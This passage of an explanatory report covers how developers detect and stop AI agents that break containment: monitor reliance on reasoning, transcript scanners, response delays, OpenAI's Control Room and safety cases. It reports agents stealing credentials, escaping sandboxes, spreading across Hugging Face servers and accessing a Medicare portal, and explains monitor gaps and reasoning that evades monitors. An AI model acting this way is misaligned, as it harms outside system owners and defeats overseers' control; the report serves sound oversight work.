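For this reason, OpenAI recommends against strong training pressure on a model's reasoning, and hides the reasoning from the automated graders that set rewards. A separate monitor can still read it and alert people. Without the reasoning, graders lack the clearest sign of cheating and will reward some answers they would otherwise have rejected. The separation is also difficult to maintain. OpenAI's plan after the July attack includes reward models that discourage misaligned behaviour during training. The technical report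 doesn't specify what these models read, and if they read the reasoning, they could create the pressure that the company wants to avoid.

Earlier models had little control over how they expressed their reasoning. Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* describes a study by OpenAI and several universities that gave 13 models instructions about their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. The models followed these instructions in between 0.1% and about 15.4% of cases. These low rates are reassuring because a model that can't control its stated reasoning can't easily use it to mislead a monitor.

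OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, and that Astra had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning. The evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to avoid detection, so it mainly shows what the model can do. In other tests, Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. OpenAI also saw no sign that Astra hid messages in ordinary-looking reasoning.

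Together, the two findings make a low number of alerts harder to interpret. Astra may trigger fewer alerts than Sol because it behaves better, because its reasoning reveals less, or both. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes OpenAI's warning that similar declines in future models would soon leave it with "significantly reduced confidence" in detecting many kinds of misbehaviour. The company is looking at alternatives, including methods that read a model's internal activity.

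Evaluators can measure how much their monitor relies on the agent's reasoning by running it twice over the same transcripts, once with the reasoning removed. If recall falls from 90% to 50%, the monitor will weaken as reasoning becomes less revealing. Checks of actions against a written scope don't have this problem, because they can detect a login to an out-of-scope server regardless of what the agent wrote beforehand.

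### Inspect Scout and Transect

Inspect Scout, which AISI built with the company Meridian Labs, is one of two free tools AISI has released for reading transcripts at scale. It runs small programs called scanners on thousands of transcripts in parallel. Some scanners search for fixed patterns, while others ask a language model a question. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout* lists support for transcripts from several other tools, including Claude Code, and for runs with several agents or summarised context.

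One of the ready-made scanners finds attempts to call unavailable tools. Evaluators use it to spot faulty test environments, but it could also serve as an early security check, since OpenAI's models probed their surroundings most where tools were missing or broken.

AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* sets out seven steps:

1. Define the purpose of the analysis.
2. Organise the transcripts.
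3. Read some of them by hand.
4. Narrow the question to signals that appear in the text.
5. Design a scanner.
6. Compare a subset of its results with a known truth, usually people's labels.
7. Use the results.

The sixth step is difficult when harmful runs are rare. If one run in 1,000 is harmful, a random set of 200 transcripts will most likely contain none, so evaluators can't use it to measure the scanner's recall. They have to add known or staged incidents and keep them separate from the examples they used to design the scanner.

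Transect, which AISI released in October 2026, builds on Inspect Scout and is meant for very long runs. Evaluators first write a specification for a family of tests, with the task's context and the categories of behaviour they want to label (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, *Transect*, 2026). Structural scanners then extract recorded facts, such as token use, operators' messages and the points where the harness summarised the context. Judged scanners use language models to classify what the agent was doing. Transect puts these facts and labels on one timeline and links each label to the passage it is based on. A reviewer could use the timeline to see whether an agent went outside its scope soon after a summary omitted an instruction.

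Pilditch and colleagues tried Transect on a run in which a Claude Opus 4.7 agent had to produce a machine-learning paper. The agent made 554 tool calls and launched 79 sub-agents to carry out parts of the work. The run generated about 13 million tokens, and a monitor that read only the main agent's text would have missed the 89% that came from sub-agents. The researchers also wrote scanners that traced which agents had opened the same shared files, much as a security team would look for contact between runs.

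Transect works on finished runs, so it can't stop an attack. Its built-in scanner for sub-agents labels them by the instructions they received, which may differ from what they did. A security reviewer would need another scanner for the sub-agents' actions.

Transect can query one model several times or query several models, and it records how far the answers agree. In some configurations, a verifier model rechecks labels with low confidence or low agreement, and a random sample of the others. Pilditch and colleagues caution that agreement shows only that a label is stable, and that testing whether it is correct requires comparing it with a human expert's validated judgement. For example, three models may wrongly agree that a login was authorised because all three missed the same line of the scope.

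## From an alert to a stopped run

In September 2026, OpenAI's monitor flagged an agent's escape within about a quarter of an hour, but staff took almost two and a half hours more to stop the run. The time an agent has to do harm is the sum of four delays:

T = detection + notification + decision + shutdown

After an agent acts, a monitor takes time to flag the action (detection), and the alert takes time to reach a person (notification). That person then needs time to decide, and the order to stop needs time to take effect. A developer can cut one of these delays to seconds and still respond slowly because of another.

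### OpenAI's rules in August and November

Suppose a monitor detects at three in the morning that an agent in training has contacted an outside server. The engineer on call needs to know how severe this is and whether she may stop the run without asking anyone. Someone must also have decided in advance what happens if she doesn't answer the page. After the stop, staff have to save the evidence, tell the server's owner and agree on what must change before the run restarts.

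When OpenAI published its technical report in August, it had rules for some of these steps and only plans for others. In November it announced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs.

| Step | In force in August 2026 | Planned in August | Announced by November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity and paging | Round-the-clock pages for the most severe alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary | Triggers and a set response for each level of severity; a list of teams that must take part | Not established |
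| Stopping the run | Paged staff may end the experiment, and should pause it if they can't dismiss the alert within 30 minutes | Clear decision rights; tools to halt runs by workload, agent or task | Researchers and monitors can stop a research job through Control Room |
| Nobody answers | No automatic stop | Automatic termination of evaluations after a short wait | A monitor can order the stop itself |
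| Restart | Separate checks of each workload | Clear rules on who approves it | An approved safety case for every research job that uses a model as an agent |

OpenAI's rules set two 30-minute limits. The first is a goal for notifying staff after a monitor flags the activity, so it excludes the time the monitor takes to detect it. The second starts when staff are paged. If the safety, security and research teams can't conclusively show within those 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. An agent could therefore keep working for an hour after a monitor flags it without anyone breaking the rules.

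Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the requirement covered all tool-using reinforcement learning and evaluations for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI extended the requirement to all tool-using work with Astra after deciding on 7 August that the model might have critical cyber capabilities.

The second limit reverses the burden of proof. On 27 June, on-call staff advised that a suspicious run could continue. The new rule would have required them to rule out a real problem first. But "expected to pause" is weaker than "must pause", so an engineer worried about interrupting an expensive training run might treat pausing as optional.

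Staff also have to save evidence before they clean up. In July, OpenAI preserved files from the outside account that its agents had used, and moved saved versions of the research model into restricted storage. Its timeline for 19 July also lists a clean-up at 17:11, 26 minutes before responders began stopping runs, which removed containers and storage that agents had created. It is unclear from the timeline who did it. Copying disks and logs as soon as an alert arrives would protect this evidence from agents and from hurried staff.

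OpenAI's plan includes notifying affected parties among the decisions that need an owner, but it sets no deadline for doing so.

### An hour's response on the July timeline

A one-hour response would have been too slow to prevent the first harm to Hugging Face, but fast enough to prevent most of what followed. The table counts time from 04:35 on 11 July, when an agent uploaded the malicious dataset. It assumes that a monitor flagged the upload at once and that staff took the full hour to respond.

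| Event | Time after the upload | Could a stop after one hour have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| A Hugging Face server disclosed production credentials | 3 minutes | No |
| Agents had the credentials on their message board | 29 minutes | No |
| An agent ran its first command on a Hugging Face server | 11 hours 32 minutes | Yes, if all the agents involved had stopped |
| Agents found a key to the company's code repositories | About 15 hours | Yes, on the same condition |
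| Agents downloaded source code | About 44 hours | Yes, on the same condition |

The condition matters because the credentials reached other agents 26 minutes after the server disclosed them. Agents in separate runs also reproduced the technique that had exposed the credentials. Stopping only the agent that uploaded the file would have left the others running, so responders would have had to stop the whole evaluation. They would also have had to warn Hugging Face, since stolen credentials stay valid after the agent stops.

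The agents spread across Hugging Face's clusters in less than 13 hours, starting with the first command at 16:07. By 17:58, they had confirmed control of several more machines. If the hour had started with that first command, staff would have stopped the agents at 17:07, probably before most of the spread. Hugging Face would still have had to remove anything the agents had left on its servers.

Preventing a disclosure that takes three minutes requires a network the agent can't leave or an automatic check that blocks the upload, because an on-call engineer can't reliably act in time.

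The 30-minute rule would have made a larger difference on 19 July. The alert came at 12:03, and responders began stopping runs five and a half hours later. Even if they had used both limits in full, they would have paused the runs by 13:03. Agents read the 956 stored secrets at 14:43 and broke out of a container at 15:59, so the rule could have prevented both.

Staff would first have needed to know which runs to pause. The alert pointed to accounts belonging to the package server, and OpenAI only later matched the alert to ExploitGym. A sensible fallback is to pause every run that can use the affected service until someone identifies the one that caused the alert.

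### The escape of 20 September

The September incident tested these rules less than a month after OpenAI published them in its technical report. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, an agent in training was trying to identify the author of a blog post from clues and scraps of text. It used a gap in the restrictions on name lookups to question a public chatbot. The table lists the times from OpenAI's account, as reported in Infobae's *OpenAI creó un sistema para frenar a sus modelos de IA* (2026), and adds the deadline under the 30-minute rule.

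| Time | Event | Minutes since the first outside reply |
|---|---|---|
| 9:50 | The agent received its first reply from the chatbot | 0 |
| 10:02 | The monitor issued an alert of the highest priority | 12 |
| 10:05 | A person acknowledged the alert | 15 |
| 10:32 | Deadline to dismiss the alert or pause the run | 42 |
| 12:34 | Staff stopped the run by hand | 164 |

Detection and notification worked well, but 149 of the 164 minutes passed after someone acknowledged the alert. The rule probably applied because this was a tool-using training run of a highly capable model. Staff missed the deadline by about two hours.

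NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that the run continued when software should have stopped it. OpenAI said this led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". Unreliable automation can be worse than none if people wait for it or assume from its inaction that nothing is wrong. A simple remedy would be for the alert to show whether the run is still active and who has to stop it.

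Staff had also misread some alerts. When an agent failed to get the information it was looking for, they sometimes concluded that it had not reached the outside, although its requests had left the sandbox. OpenAI later found other cases of agents reaching outside services by the same general route, and its monitor had rated some of them less severe than the company expected. The 12-minute alert is therefore a good result in one case, but weak evidence of the monitor's usual speed.

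OpenAI responded by blocking the route at two independent levels, either of which should be enough. It also limited name lookups to a short list of domains and record types. The model involved will not return to training, and OpenAI planned to start a new run.

### Control Room

OpenAI announced Control Room on 9 November. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how it works. Each research job gets an identification number when it starts. Whenever the job needs output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room that the number still has permission. To stop the job, a researcher or monitor marks the number as terminated in Control Room, and the software then rejects further requests.

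The order takes up to 35 seconds to work because the software briefly stores recent permissions to handle the volume of requests. OpenAI is trying to eliminate this delay. The design does not depend on the job's own code, which researchers change often and which may not respond to an order to stop.

Control Room's main benefit is that a monitor can order a shutdown without waiting for a person. It also shortens the shutdown itself, though that was not the main delay in September. If the alert had come after 12 minutes, as it did in September, the agent would have stopped within 13 minutes of its first outside reply. On 11 July, a stop that fast would not have kept the credentials from leaking, but it would have come about 15 minutes before agents posted them on the message board.

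The system cuts off the model but leaves the job's other programs running. If an agent had started a script that uploaded a file every minute, the script could keep uploading after the model stopped. Responders also need to freeze the sandbox and close its network connections.

Control Room also can't stop a model that runs outside it. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that OpenAI continuously checks for models running outside the system. Control Room covers only internal research because, according to OpenAI, its public products run on more centralised infrastructure where it can already withdraw a model quickly.

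### Searches of old runs and late notices

When a run has already ended, the delay is in finding the harm and telling the people affected. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent looking for figures on public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to an Australian Medicare portal. It opened public files and some private ones. Australian authorities said the agent had not accessed individuals' personal data and that the portal does not handle medical records or individual payments.

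OpenAI found the case on 11 August, during a review of its models' past activity, and told the Australian government on 10 September. The search took 54 days to reach the case, and telling the government took another 30. An investigator may need some of those 30 days to establish what happened, but the portal's owner could have used them to close the gap and check its own logs. A short early warning followed by a fuller account would have allowed both.

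OpenAI has notified dozens of outside organisations that its agents got around security controls or affected their systems in other unwanted ways. Mediafax lists agents that used exposed passwords, reached parts of websites meant for internal use, or bypassed paywalls. The review will last several months, so the number may rise. Not every notice involves a serious intrusion, since getting past a paywall is much less harmful than stealing production credentials.

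Nolan (2026) reports that a swarm of OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki earlier in the year and that the company confirmed this only after Reuters published the story. Unnamed employees told Reuters they had known about the activity for weeks. Their account resembles the events of May, when people inside OpenAI saw a problem but word of it did not reach those responsible for acting on it.

On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing such cases, along with six reports. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*, an incident can qualify even if it caused no harm and shows no wider pattern. Báo Gia Lai's *OpenAI phát hiện thêm nhiều trường hợp mô hình AI* reports that OpenAI sorts cases by whether it can prepare them for publication directly or must first do a small or large investigation. OpenAI says the six cases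 don't show how often its models misbehave. Public disclosure doesn't replace notifying a system's owner directly, because the owner needs details that would be unsafe to publish.

### Pauses and restart conditions

OpenAI paused work twice in the summer and autumn. After the Hugging Face incident, it stopped frontier models in its research clusters from doing work that could execute code or use internet-capable tools. It restored a more limited way to run code fairly quickly, then checked each workload separately. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for models intended for release.

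Anthropic's reported position changed during August. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that Anthropic saw no need to slow down. By 1 September, *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face* (Kahn, 2026) listed a temporary pause in some of Anthropic's training among the week's news. The two reports may be compatible, because a company can suspend its riskiest training environments without slowing its work overall.

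| Organisation | What it paused | Duration | Safeguards added |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, after July | Reinforcement learning for models intended for release; its largest planned run | Two weeks; the largest run until 28 August | Stronger isolation, network limits and monitoring |
| OpenAI, after 20 September | Training, evaluation and other tool-using work with its most capable models | 11 days | No live internet access in training; two independent blocks on the route used |
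| Anthropic | External cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks | A classifier that blocks escape attempts; continuous monitoring by outside evaluators |
| AISI | Its highest-risk cyber evaluations | Until about 1 October for most work | Tighter internet controls, real-time monitoring and a review of test design |

The length of a pause is weak evidence of how careful it was. AISI depended on one type of evaluation for part of its work, while OpenAI had to interrupt research across many clusters. OpenAI's staged restart seems sound because it let safety and alignment research move to the new environments first while many other workloads waited. OpenAI also kept ExploitGym disabled and did not automatically clear even lower-risk cyber tests.

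Most of the listed conditions are safeguards to install, and it is easier to confirm that they are installed than that they work together. For example, staff had repaired the known flaw before OpenAI's first restart in July, but agents found another within two days. Before a restart, a team could stage an escape on a system it owns and require the full chain, from detection to shutdown, to finish within a set time. OpenAI did something similar with its long-running model, turning past failures into new evaluations before it restored limited access.

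### Safety cases for training runs

A safety case can set out such evidence before work begins. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The method comes from safety-critical industries. In August 2024, AISI had already described safety cases as covering training as well as deployment.

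The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that on 29 September OpenAI proposed guidelines for alignment training, containment and monitoring in frontier reinforcement learning. Developers would remove faulty tasks from their training data, attack their own sandboxes to find gaps, and keep transcripts in storage that nobody can overwrite. A severe alert would page someone and automatically pause the run. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that AI developers can't yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

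By November, OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job that uses a model as an agent. OpenAI moved quickly from aspiring to this to requiring it, but the requirement does not specify how strong the argument in each case has to be. OpenAI also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, or from internal use to public release.

A safety case for a training run might argue that agents can't reach the internet and that, if one does, staff or software will stop it before serious harm. The second claim needs evidence of how long each step of the response takes. Even if OpenAI had shown before 20 September that its monitor raised alerts quickly, the argument would still have failed because nobody stopped the run in time.

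Drills could provide this evidence. Suppose the case claims that staff and software will stop at least 90% of escapes within 15 minutes. The team would need 29 successful drills in a row to support that claim with 95% confidence, because a system that succeeds only 90% of the time would have about a 5% chance (0.9²⁹) of passing all 29. The drills would also have to resemble real escapes, because a response that works against a familiar escape route might fail against a new one.

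*Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which AISI published on 12 October, sets out the technical practices AISI considers most urgent and how it will work with industry and others to develop them. The post is a step towards a common standard that developers and evaluators could use to judge whether a safety case is good enough.

### The cost of stopping by mistake

A false stop wastes computing time and delays research, so staff need to know how certain they should be before they act. Let p be the probability that an alert is real, H the harm that a stop would prevent and C the cost of a mistaken stop. Stopping is the cheaper choice when:

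p × H > (1 − p) × C

Suppose a mistaken stop costs $40,000 in idle computers and a real escape would cause $2 million of harm. Stopping is then worthwhile whenever p is above about 2%, even though up to 49 of every 50 stops would be mistaken. In the earlier example, 8.3% of the single monitor's alerts were true, which is well above this threshold.

If each of that monitor's 999 false alerts stopped the same training job for two hours, the job would lose 83 days. A developer can reduce the delay by pausing only the agent that triggered the alert, saving its state, and resuming it if the alert is false. Control Room stops the whole job, which is more disruptive but safer when agents in that job may have shared information. A sensible rule would pause one agent for an isolated warning and the whole job when there is evidence that agents have been in contact.

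Control Room can also stop everything by mistake. If the service fails, it blocks all requests until it recovers, which is called failing closed. Infobae reports that OpenAI first applied this to research on its most advanced models and planned to extend it to the rest within days. A service that worked 99.9% of the time would still interrupt research for almost nine hours a year. This is reasonable, because if requests went through during a failure, an agent could escape control by disabling the service.

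Monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the model output it covers, according to Help Net Security. The developer bears this cost and the losses from every false stop, while outsiders bear much of the harm from a missed escape. A developer that considers only its own losses will therefore stop too few runs, which is a good reason for outsiders to review its rules.

### What outside reviewers can check

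Outsiders can check a developer's timeline where another organisation kept its own records. They could use Hugging Face's logs, for example, to confirm when agents entered its systems, but not to learn when OpenAI's staff received an alert or why they waited. METR and Redwood's investigation of the July attack did not cover OpenAI's detection and response, so the public account of both still comes mainly from OpenAI.

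The evidence for Control Room has the same weakness. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has published no independent test results for it. The company also hasn't disclosed how many jobs it has stopped or how many of those stops were mistakes. Outside readers can understand the design but can't verify that every research job uses it or that stops take at most 35 seconds under heavy load.

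AISI has tested frontier AI companies' internal monitors by trying to get past them. These tests can show what a monitor misses, but they may not show whether the person on call stops a run after a correct alert. To test that, a reviewer with access could stage a harmless escape without telling the response team when it will happen, and measure how long the model keeps producing output.

Routine figures would help too, such as the number of severe alerts, the share that staff dismissed within 30 minutes and the longest time taken to stop a run. Developers could publish these without revealing how their monitors work. Safety cases are harder to publish in full because they may describe weaknesses that an attacker or an agent could use. OpenAI says its internal Safety Advisory Group may review its decisions, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. An independent reviewer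 could read the confidential version, try to refute it and publish a judgement on whether the evidence supports the claims.
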